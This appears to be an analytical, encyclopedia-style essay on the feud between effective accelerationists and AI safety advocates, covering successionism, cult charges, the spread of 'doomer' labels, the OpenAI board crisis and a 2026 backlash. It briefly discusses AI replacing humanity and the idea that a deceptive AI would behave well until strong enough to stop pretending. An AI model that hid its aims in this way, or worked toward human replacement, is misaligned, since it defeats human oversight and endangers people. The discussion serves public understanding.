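A more serious accusation is that e/acc accepts the end of humanity. Some safety advocates call people who welcome AI as humanity's replacement "successionists". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* defines successionist ideologies as those that present the replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* uses the harsher term "pro-extinctionist" for people who aren't bothered by human extinction, some of whom hope to bring it about. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) opened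 with the claim that, if one takes AGI seriously, e/acc's aim amounts to speeding up "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines".

These labels conflate three attitudes: expecting machine minds to outlast people, not minding if they do, and hoping that people disappear. The founding essay supports the first and comes close to the second. It states that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and that consciousness will have to move to non-biological substrates to reach the stars. It encourages people to work directly on that move, but attributes the "post-humanist" position only to parts of e/acc, including Beff Jezos. Nothing in the essay expresses a hope that people will die. Its word for the move, "transduced", could mean copying human minds into machines or letting machines take over from humans.

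Verdon was more reassuring in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. He thought people would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside wholly artificial minds. Fridman raised the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon replied that people keep running only the systems they find useful, and that this pressure would tame AI much as domestication turned wolves into dogs. Someone who believes this can want faster AI without accepting extinction, because they don't expect extinction to follow.

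Verdon's measure of progress is harder to defend. He said that effective altruists count happiness and suffering, whereas e/acc measures civilisation by its energy use, which he considers objective and hard to game. A civilisation of machines that used more energy than ours would score higher on this measure, even with no people left. "Pro-extinction" misstates what Verdon says he wants, but his critics are right that his measure gives him no reason to object to a future without humans.

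Andreessen has a different standard. He insists that the "techno-capital machine" "serves us", and he hopes for 50 billion people or more. He takes the machine's name from Nick Land. *The no-human future* (2026) describes Land's work as much darker than technologists think. In December 2023, one safety advocate was confident that Verdon would accept human extinction, but guessed that only about 15 per cent of people using the e/acc tag would too. The figure came from informal surveys and is very rough, but it suggests that "successionist" describes a minority of them.

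The idea is older than e/acc and has spread beyond it. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to digital minds taking over. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article, reported that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had attended a successionist event, though their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with the idea. Safety advocates also discuss it among themselves. In *Alignment and succession*, a commenter on one of their forums pointed out that replacing every human with a copy of one AI model would be successionism without any goal of endless growth.

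Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* called the visions of effective altruism and accelerationism "more or less identical". It placed them an inch apart on an imaginary five-foot map of ideologies, with the study of AI's present harms three feet away. That small difference may still matter, because two people can both welcome digital minds and disagree about whether the first powerful ones will have values that anybody would want.

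### The same word for safety advocates

Accelerationists were calling safety advocates a cult before The Information used the word for e/acc. Andreessen did so in his June 2023 essay. That December the technology writer Mike Solana defended e/acc as a funny meme, not a cult, and said effective altruism increasingly looked like a cult.

Some critics use the word "cult" for both camps. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes a "cult of AI" whose believers expect an all-knowing machine to solve humanity's problems and hope to upload their minds and merge with it. She traces it to a set of ideologies that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres named TESCREAL, which includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (roughly, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). Her main targets are billionaires such as Musk,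 and she gives good reasons to ask what they believe before trusting them with so much power. But her definition puts people who want to ban superintelligence in the same cult as people who want to build it, because both groups believe such a machine is possible. Supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons likewise agree that the bombs work.

"Cult" has no agreed definition, and many scholars of religion avoid the word because they consider it an insult. In ordinary use it implies most of the following: an authority that members can't challenge, isolation from outsiders, serious consequences for leaving, and beliefs that no evidence could change.

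E/acc has little formal authority. Verdon said that there was no organisation, that he should not control the movement "in any way", and that anyone could leave or start a rival version. He is not a neutral witness, but Vitalik Buterin did start a rival version, d/acc, and Verdon discussed it calmly as an attempt at a middle position. Safety advocates and effective altruists have institutes, funders and admired thinkers, so some people have power over others' careers. Verdon complained that effective altruists influence governments and most AI organisations, but any successful lobby has influence over outsiders, and this doesn't show that members must obey anyone. The best-known safety advocates and effective altruists publicly disagree about p(doom) by a factor of ten or more.

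Safety advocates look worse than accelerationists on isolation and the difficulty of leaving. An e/acc supporter can usually leave by deleting a tag that, according to The New Atlantis, people added to their names and profiles to show solidarity. Some of effective altruism's roughly 7,000 active members depend on the same small circle for work, funding and friends, so leaving could mean losing a job as well as friends. The same is true of many political parties and small academic fields, and nobody seems to have measured whether it is worse in effective altruism. Critics have also described parts of the movement's Bay Area scene as toxic and sexually exploitative towards women, and one safety advocate admitted in the 2023 debate about "doomer" that members can put pressure on each other over p(doom). But members also work in governments, universities and large companies, where they meet plenty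 of people who disagree with them.

Both camps hold some beliefs that are hard to test. Verdon compared the thermodynamic tendency towards growth to gravity, which works whether or not one believes in it. Yet he also called pessimism a destructive force, because he thinks believing in a bad future makes it more likely. This is the most cult-like idea in e/acc, since it treats doubt as harmful and gives followers a reason to avoid bad news. Verdon also told Fridman that he welcomed scepticism, which is hard to reconcile with that idea.

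Safety advocates can also explain away good news. If an AI system behaves well, someone who fears deception can answer that a dangerous system would do the same until it was strong enough to stop pretending. The answer may be correct, but a person who gives it every time has made their belief in the danger impossible to refute. Researchers can avoid this by stating in advance which experimental results would lower their estimates of the risk.

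Even if e/acc and safety advocates both behaved like cults, that would not settle whether competition between companies will keep AI useful to people, as Verdon's comparison with dogs assumes, or whether anyone can control a system more capable than its makers.

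## How the labels spread on X and into the press

E/acc began on Twitter, which Elon Musk renamed X in July 2023, and people in AI still do much of their arguing there. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), AI enthusiasts are "a tiny subset" of X's users, and X had fewer daily mobile users in January 2026 than its rival Threads (125 million against 141.5 million). But those enthusiasts include investors, founders and researchers whose posts reporters quote, so a label could get from X into newspapers without becoming popular on X.

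### How a label spreads

Twitter long limited ordinary posts to 280 characters, which favoured short names such as "doomer" (six characters) over descriptions such as "people who think advanced AI could cause catastrophe" (52). The limit can't explain why the names that caught on were insults, since it would also have favoured short polite ones.

Quote-posts, which show someone else's post underneath the quoter's comment, help to explain that. When an accelerationist quotes a safety advocate and adds "doomer", other accelerationists see both the insult and an example to laugh at. The advocate's followers see the insult once the advocate answers. In August 2023 Emmett Shear told another user that he was a doomer about human-level AI but "basically e/acc" about everything else. He was plainly annoyed, but his answer showed both labels to his followers. Three months later, when OpenAI briefly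 made him chief executive, *Doomer vs Accelerationist* (Waite, 2023) reprinted the post in the culture magazine Dazed.

People seem to use quoting and reposting for different purposes. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) found that users who shared posts by Musk or Joe Biden mostly either reposted them or quoted them, and rarely did both. This is consistent with people reposting what they like and quoting what they want to dispute, but two very famous accounts are weak evidence of how people treat posts by everyone else.

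Supporters spread the "e/acc" label by adding it to their X display names, which appear above every post they make, whatever the subject. Mother Jones wrote that Garry Tan and Martin Shkreli, a convicted fraudster who later founded a medical AI company, did this "as a badge of pride". The design theorist Ruby Justice Thelot, quoted by Studio Dirt, compared the habit to naming one's college in a profile, since people like to be associated with a group that reflects well on them. Reporters could use the label to identify supporters without interviewing them, but it didn't reliably show what those supporters believed. Andreessen added it in 2023, the same year he told the founders' audience that he was unsure whether he was a full effective accelerationist.

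Both the accelerationists' own label and the insults appeared in memes. The founders condensed their 2022 essay into four lines, ending with "accelerate" in spaced-out capitals. Steinberg (2023), in *Move fast and make things*, reported that an OpenAI employee designed the logo, an exponential curve, and that Beff Jezos ran a merchandise shop. Steinberg also reported that the founders' audio discussions, once tiny, were drawing up to 10,000 listeners by December 2023. In one of these discussions in March 2023, the musician Grimes warned them that they were "freaking people out" and that "powerful people are watching this", according to The New Atlantis.

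### What research on political posts suggests

The best reason to expect hostile labels to spread comes from research on American party politics. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. In each post, they counted words referring to the author's own political side, words referring to the other side, and several kinds of emotional language. They then estimated how each additional word was related to sharing, controlling for factors such as the account's number of followers.

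Each additional word about the other side was associated with a 67% increase in the odds that people shared the post. For general identity terms such as "leftist" and "right-wing", the closest equivalents to "doomer", the increase was 91%. It was only 14% for a word expressing negative emotion, and a word about the author's own side made no reliable difference. On Facebook, posts about the other side also drew many more "angry" and "haha" reactions.

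Rathje and colleagues did not study AI, and they stress that their results are correlations. They counted all mentions of opponents, friendly or not. One of their most-shared examples from liberal outlets, with 82,886 shares, was a plain report that President Trump had been impeached. The study is therefore good evidence that people share posts about their opponents, but weaker evidence that an insult gets more shares than a civil name. The effect was larger for politicians (99%) than for news outlets (41%), perhaps because politicians' followers are more partisan. If so, accounts with "e/acc" in their names would probably resemble the politicians more than the news outlets.

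Hostile posts don't always get the most engagement. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) studied 62,118 Facebook posts from July 2024, when Joe Biden ended his campaign and a gunman shot Donald Trump. Before the shooting, conservative posts that attacked the other side got 43% more engagement than those that didn't, and posts expressing solidarity got 36% more. In the week after it, posts expressing solidarity got 53% more and hostile posts got 20% more. Solidarity also overtook hostility among liberals after Biden withdrew. Suddenly losing a leader seems to make people rally round their own side, which is relevant to what happened at OpenAI.

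### The OpenAI board crisis

When Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, several users replied to ask what it was. The philosophy was still considered obscure in September 2023, when The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) reported that the tag was "popping up in user profiles".

On Friday 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it and giving little further explanation. Some people on X blamed doomers. Eight hours after the dismissal a young entrepreneur, Christian Lewis, called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo". On Saturday Andreessen posted "E/acc!" in support of his own side, but he also reposted a thread that began with Matt Parlmer, the head of a manufacturing company, telling "doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt". Beff Jezos joined in with advice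 to keep company boards "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Posts that weekend expressed both solidarity and hostility, and nobody has measured which spread further.

The press picked up the vocabulary within two days. On Sunday 19 November, Lichtenberg (2023) quoted these posts in Fortune's *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* and described an "accelerationist vs. doomer" tension built into OpenAI's structure. The same day, The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* divided the industry into "doomers" and "boomers", and on Monday The Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War* brought the same two labels to readers in South Korea. Other outlets wrote for people who had seen the words on X but didn't understand them. The Peak's *Why the philosophical rift at OpenAI might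 become everyone's problem*, for example, offered help to anyone wondering why "those 'e/acc' accounts on X are so riled up". In these cases, the words went from X to the press, though critics had been using "doomer" in articles about AI since February.

The story of a doomer coup, which spread the labels so widely, may have been wrong. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, that existential risk played little part in the decision and that the board's main worry was that Altman was gathering power and escaping its oversight. This account comes from one anonymous source with an obvious interest in making the board look sensible, but it fits the board's original complaint about candour better than the coup story does.

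The labels also distorted accounts of how employees responded. A source told Steinberg that almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to resign unless Altman returned were "of the e/acc mindset". But Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman days earlier and now regretted it, also signed. Employees could have signed out of loyalty or fear that the company would collapse, without holding any view about the pace of AI.

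In early December the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a defence conference that "effective acceleration", meaning effective accelerationism, was too dangerous to embrace with AI. The name had started as a joke on Twitter about eighteen months earlier. "Decel" took longer to reach general readers. Cambridge's dictionary blog defined it in July 2024, and 404 Media used it in a 2025 headline about the president.

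### The naming of Beff Jezos

At the beginning of December 2023, while interest in the crisis was still high, Forbes revealed that Guillaume Verdon ran the Beff Jezos account. It had matched details that Jezos gave about himself with public facts about Verdon, and an audio expert had compared recordings of the two voices. Forbes argued that the account's growing influence made its owner's identity a matter of public interest.

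Verdon confirmed the story, posted a photograph of himself the next day and announced $14.1 million in funding for his computer hardware company, Extropic. Journalists could now write about a physicist who had worked at Google's parent company instead of a cartoonish pseudonym. The interview with Lex Fridman followed the same month. Naming him probably made e/acc easier to cover and harder to dismiss, but there is no good way to separate this effect from that of the crisis two weeks earlier.

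It is also unclear how many e/acc supporters there were for the press to cover. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who had sought allies in e/acc, told Dodds that it seemed to have no conferences, meetings or foundations. One supporter had organised a gathering of about 65 people, and hundreds had come to an e/acc club night in November. Both turnouts were small for one side of a major debate.

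### Two names for many sides

Press guides to the dispute still divided people into two sides but differed on who belonged to each. In *People disagree about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, broadcast during the crisis, NPR used The Economist's pair of labels and asked David Kiron, an editor at MIT Sloan Management Review, to define them. Almost three years later, on 15 September 2026, eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* carried a who's who by the news agency AFP that still opened with "the doomers".

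| Guide | Names for the sides | Who counts as a doomer |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, November 2023 | Accelerationists, doomers | People worried about existential risk, led by Elon Musk |
| NPR, November 2023 | Boomers, doomers | People worried about misuse, lost creativity and damage to relationships |
| Waite, November 2023 | Accelerationists, doomers | People with a high p(doom) |
| eNCA, September 2026 | Accelerationists, doomers, a cautious middle | People who warn about AI's impact, such as Dario Amodei |

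Kiron's definition doesn't mention extinction, so a schoolteacher who worries that pupils will stop learning to write would be a doomer under it. Because the guide has only two categories, every new person or institution has to go into one of them or somewhere in between. The interviewer then asked whether the US government belonged "in the doomer category" because it wanted guardrails on AI, and Kiron answered that the government was trying to straddle the line.

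AFP added a third group of large companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, that talk about safety while trying to keep regulation light. That group does not include critics of present-day harms. The day before, Lennard (2026) had complained in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Émile Torres had made a similar complaint to Dodds in early 2024, calling the argument between EA and e/acc "a family dispute" that left out bias, discrimination and the environment.

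A reporter who interviews a safety advocate wants someone to disagree, and e/acc offers colourful people who will. *What is up with e/acc*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, suggests that the movement "barely exists" and that this demand makes it look larger. The real opposition, it says, may be more like an OpenAI employee who has heard a little about AI risk and never got round to thinking about it. The author had spoken to only about three e/acc supporters, so this is a guess, but it is plausible because a documentary can more easily feature Beff Jezos than someone who hasn't thought about the question.

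Bristow and colleagues thought traditional and social media had overstated the extent of the quarrel between alignment researchers and critics of present-day harms, and warned that this could become self-fulfilling. Guides like these could have the same effect. The hostility is real, though, and Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, described another surge of it on X in the same month as AFP's guide.

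### What nobody has counted

Nobody seems to have published a monthly count of how often people used "doomer", "decel" or "e/acc" on X. Without one, there is no way to tell how much the OpenAI crisis increased use of these labels, which camp insulted the other more, or whether posts with the labels spread further than posts making the same point without them. Newspaper articles can't replace such a count, because the ones people notice are the ones that used the words.

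A study of the label "TERF", a usually hostile term for feminists who exclude trans women, shows the kind of evidence that is missing for "doomer". *Feminism, gender identity and polarization in TikTok and Twitter* (2025) collected 24,714 tweets containing "TERF", mapped who retweeted whom among 10,449 users, and sorted those users into 980 communities. A similar map for "doomer" could show whether the word stayed among accelerationists or spread to other groups. Researchers would need to read the tweets carefully as well as count them, because people also use "doomer" about the climate, and some safety advocates use it about themselves.

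The existing studies of AI discussion on X don't show how the labels spread. *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives* (2024) covers eight years of tweets but stops at the end of 2022. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) examines networks and sentiment around the 2023 pause letter, not what the camps called each other. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) compares how much attention posts from the capital and labour sides received. Sorting posts by keyword showed almost no difference, while sorting them by account type showed a roughly threefold difference, and the pattern did not appear on Reddit. Counting "doomer" by keyword alone, or on X alone, might be misleading in the same way.

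Limited access to data is one likely reason for the gap. In May 2023, six months before the OpenAI crisis, The Verge reported that Twitter's new data access policy was discouraging academic research. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) cites that article.

*AI discourse analyzed*, an informal project posted on an effective altruist forum, is the nearest thing to a network study of the whole debate. It started from about 50 hand-picked accounts, expanded to about 740 through their connections, and used AI to summarise some 400,000 tweets and group the accounts by their views. It found five groups rather than two: people who think institutions and safeguards can make AI safe, people with a high p(doom), people who want to scale AI up quickly, defenders of open-source AI, and sceptics who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI and care more about present harms. Its author called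 it "an exploration in sensemaking". A different starting list might have produced different groups, and the project excluded accounts with more than 300,000 followers, so it can't show how the most prominent accounts spread the labels.

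## The charge that the other side's opinion is manufactured

Accelerationists argue that a few rich donors have paid to make the public afraid of AI. Safety advocates argue that AI companies and their investors are paying for the backlash against that fear. Both charges are about where public opinion comes from, unlike the charge of regulatory capture. If an opinion looks widespread only because someone paid to promote it, politicians have less reason to respond to it.

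People who make either charge tend to treat three questions as one: who paid for a message, whether the people spreading it worked together, and whether it is true. Answering one doesn't answer the others. A paid advertisement can be accurate, volunteers can coordinate without being paid, and thousands of people who have never met can repeat the same mistake.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

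In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued on X that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaire donors and the groups they fund, as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). The phrase adapts "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's 1961 name for the alliance between the armed forces and the companies that arm them. It implies that doomers predict disaster for the money.

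Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping organisations that warn about AI. She lists hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to the most advanced systems, and traces much of their money to a few donors with ties to effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the failed exchange FTX. By her count they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most. She concludes that the movement is "a top down one" rather than a grassroots one.

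The funding is real. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, which responded to the label "doomer" but did not address the amount of funding.

Sacks's term for the funding, "propaganda money", is harder to justify. Open Philanthropy has paid for technical research on alignment, some of it at AI companies. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that it reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which would make little sense as part of a campaign to turn the public against AI. Other grants did buy influence in Washington. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, and it has funded the salaries of fellows working on AI at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for congressional committees.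 Critics can reasonably object to one donor paying for so many policy staff, but paying people to advise officials is not the same as funding propaganda to frighten voters.

The donors may soon have more money to give. Pirate Wires, a publication that leans towards the accelerationists, expects people who made fortunes at AI companies to give on the scale of ten Andrew Carnegies. It expects much of this money to pass through a few organisations close to effective altruism, such as Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). If that forecast is right, money from the AI industry will fund warnings about AI as well as the campaign against those warnings.

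To connect the funding with public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries also differ in their economies, their news media and what people feel free to tell a pollster, so the poll doesn't show why Americans are warier. Comparing American opinion before and after the spending would provide better evidence, though many other things changed over those years, including AI itself.

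Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied to Roytburg that if the donors had manufactured the public's fears, people should mostly fear what the donors fear, but they worried instead about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. This was a good reply in 2025 but a weaker one by September 2026, when many Americans were telling pollsters that they feared extinction too. Adelstein also pointed out that the hundreds of university laboratories, non-profits and blogs that Weiss-Blatt pointed to share a vocabulary but not necessarily a plan.

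In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) reported that Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately suggested in October 2025 that some safety groups served themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Groups that spoke to Zeff called this an attempt to intimidate critics. Kwon's suspicion of billionaire backers is somewhat inconsistent with OpenAI's own history, given the reported $30 million grant.

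### The charge against the industry

Safety advocates were making the opposite accusation well before September 2026. In January, more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to stop advanced AI chips from reaching China. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found suspicious similarities between their posts and suspected a coordinated but slapdash campaign. Similar wording is fairly good evidence of a shared script, since people who form an opinion separately seldom word it the same way. It is weaker evidence of payment, because influencers also copy one another and accept talking points without being paid.

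The industry's political spending is easier to establish. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reported that Sacks had given his blessing to an operation with more than $100 million to spend on the 2026 midterm elections. Its purpose was to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher regulation. This sum is not directly comparable with Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion, because her figure covers years of grants, many of them for research, and the $100 million is for one election. Neither figure shows how much a camp has spent on changing public opinion about AI.

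Accelerationists also have unusually good access to the president. Sacks left his White House post in 2026 but co-chairs the president's science council. Its members include Marc Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and David Friedberg, who co-hosts the technology podcast "All-In" with Sacks. In May the White House, alarmed by the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, considered reviewing the most advanced models for 90 days before release. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI and would help China. Kush Desai, a White House spokesperson, told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

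This is strong evidence that the industry influences the government. But like the Horizon fellowships, it concerns officials, so it is of little use in judging whether ordinary people's doubts about regulation are their own.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". He also thought people underestimated what AI could do, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story that MPR News carried the next day.

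The software blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. X counts repeat views by the same person, so fewer than 169 million people saw the posts, but the audience was still very large for a little-known researcher.

Coxon's former colleagues mostly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). paddo adds that Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published an essay calling for a slower pace.

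Conservative commentators were suspicious within two days. On 10 September, *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) pointed out that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. Sacks and his co-hosts devoted much of their next podcast episode to the reaction. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), they suggested that it was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and with the threat that open-source AI posed to the leading companies. "Psyop", short for "psychological operation", is a military term for an effort to influence what a foreign population or an enemy believes. Online, people use it for almost any event they think was staged to manipulate the public. By 15 September, *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (Pinsker, 2026) was applying the term to both AI doomerism and Gavin Newsom's presidential prospects.

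On 14 September Donald Trump joined in with a series of posts on Truth Social, his own social network, calling the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" against America and himself. He grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, all of which he considers hoaxes, and called himself "the Hoax Buster". The same day Jensen Huang of Nvidia interrupted an onstage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles to take a call from Trump. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

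Trump also asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. Sacks had answered that question for almost a year with the charge of regulatory capture. On 16 September he called the panic over AI a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, as Hallas reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). This would have been a strange method for Anthropic to choose, because Coxon, one of its own researchers, publicly accused it of acting irresponsibly while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

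Other officials criticised effective altruism. Early that week a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

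Effective altruism was a convenient target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which 70% of members leaned left, about 69% were men, and the average age was 32. Members were highly educated, and some have supported open borders. Attacking a small, unusual group also carries less political risk than attacking the many voters who worry about AI, including some of Trump's own.

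The following week, a memo on effective altruism began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The shrimp remark referred to discussions among effective altruists about whether shrimp are conscious. The memo also dwelt on abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but did not tie any of them directly to Amodei.

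The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built effective altruism's network. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser listed their connections, including Daniela Amodei's husband, who once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. Some connections are well documented, and Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But both Amodeis deny belonging to it, and the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who began its best-known giving pledge in 2009, are usually considered its founders.

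Trump's allies had practical reasons to choose Amodei as the face of "doomerism". Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had also called for a slower pace, but Amodei had already fallen out with the administration, and sources told Curi and Caputo that his politics made him an easy foil. One senior official said that White House staff had earlier advised against a meeting with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". Like Trump's supporters, a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company was hostile to effective altruism, calling the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous. Still, Basu reported that people inside AI laboratories feared voters would come to hear any warning about catastrophe as an attack on Trump.

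### The Model Republic study

On 25 September Tyler Johnston published *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* in the newsletter Model Republic. It was the most detailed attempt so far to trace the backlash. By then Coxon's posts had 173 million views. Johnston asked whether the attacks on safety advocates were honest scepticism about well-funded groups or a campaign by the AI industry and its political allies.

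Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts spreading hostile claims about safety advocates. Johnston then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and plotted how often these accounts used each one over time. The nine included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", arguing that existing liability law could replace regulation, and criticising METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thought Amodei's essay, which came out at around the same time, probably explained the sudden interest in METR.

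Johnston attributed much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives working for the industry, but also named active participants who did not fit that description.

| Accounts named | Connection, according to Johnston |
|---|---|
| Leading The Future, Innovation Council Action | Political advocacy groups affiliated with the industry |
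| Alliance for the Future | Anti-regulation group that does not disclose its donors |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital firm that funds some of the political advocacy |
| The White House | Government |
| "All-In" podcast | Ties to the White House and Innovation Council Action |
| Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams | No known ties to the industry |
| Jim Stewartson | Critic on the left who dismisses fears about AI as industry hype |

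Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a paid campaign fits the accusers as well as it fits their targets, but acknowledged that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk and deserve scepticism.

The study is useful evidence about who took part, but Johnston is not a neutral observer. The article calls growing concern about AI a "preference cascade", meaning that people were finally admitting what they already thought, and calls the other side's motives "less-than-pure". In January, Johnston had also accused an AI bill's opponents of coordination. This doesn't make the count wrong, but another researcher might have drawn the nine categories differently or separated plain disagreement about liability law from insults about cults.

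A larger problem is that Johnston chose the accounts because they spread hostile claims. The study can therefore show which of them have ties to the industry, but not what share of all hostile opinion came from such accounts. If 50 prominent critics had ties and 50,000 obscure ones did not, a search for the most active critics could still find mostly the 50. The number of posts is also a poor measure of how many people read them or changed their minds.

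The timing is ambiguous too. Posts would have risen together after 8 September whether the White House or an investor had given an order, or dozens of people who dislike AI regulation had read the same viral thread and got angry. Better evidence of coordination would be identical phrases appearing within minutes of each other, posts that anticipated news before it was public, or leaked instructions.

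Johnston did not make a matching count for safety advocates, by checking how many of the accounts that praised Coxon belonged to people whose employers receive money from Coefficient Giving or similar donors. Such a count would probably have shown many such accounts and a steep rise after 8 September. Without it, the study can't show that the backlash was more organised than the alarm that prompted it.

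### Money, coordination and truth

Nobody has produced evidence that anyone paid Coxon to resign. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. That doesn't rule out other rewards, such as fame or a job with a safety group, but he gave up the shares first. On the other side, employees of Andreessen Horowitz and the industry's advocacy groups earn their living from people who want less regulation. Most say so in their profiles or on their websites, and many would presumably hold the same opinions anyway.

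There is some evidence that safety advocates planned the publicity. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (Pirate Wires, 24 September 2026) reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organisation. One source claimed that the firm had also booked Nate Soares of MIRI in advance for interviews that coincided with the resignation.

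If the unnamed sources are right, Coxon's denial was misleading and some safety advocates knew what was coming. Sacks's word "orchestrated" would then be partly fair for the television interviews, which a public relations firm can book. It still wouldn't explain the size of the audience well, because a firm can't make millions of strangers share a post. Nor would it explain why Hubinger agreed with Coxon in public, even though Hubinger's employer had good reason to want the story to fade.

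The administration's campaign was more obviously coordinated, because the Pentagon and the White House promoted the same slogan under their own names. Judging by the memo, Trump's allies also seem to have been preparing common talking points. But the memo began circulating about two weeks after Coxon resigned, so it can't have caused the first spike that Johnston found. The president was posting from his own account, so his posts weren't a "psyop" in the usual online sense, which requires someone to hide who is behind a message.

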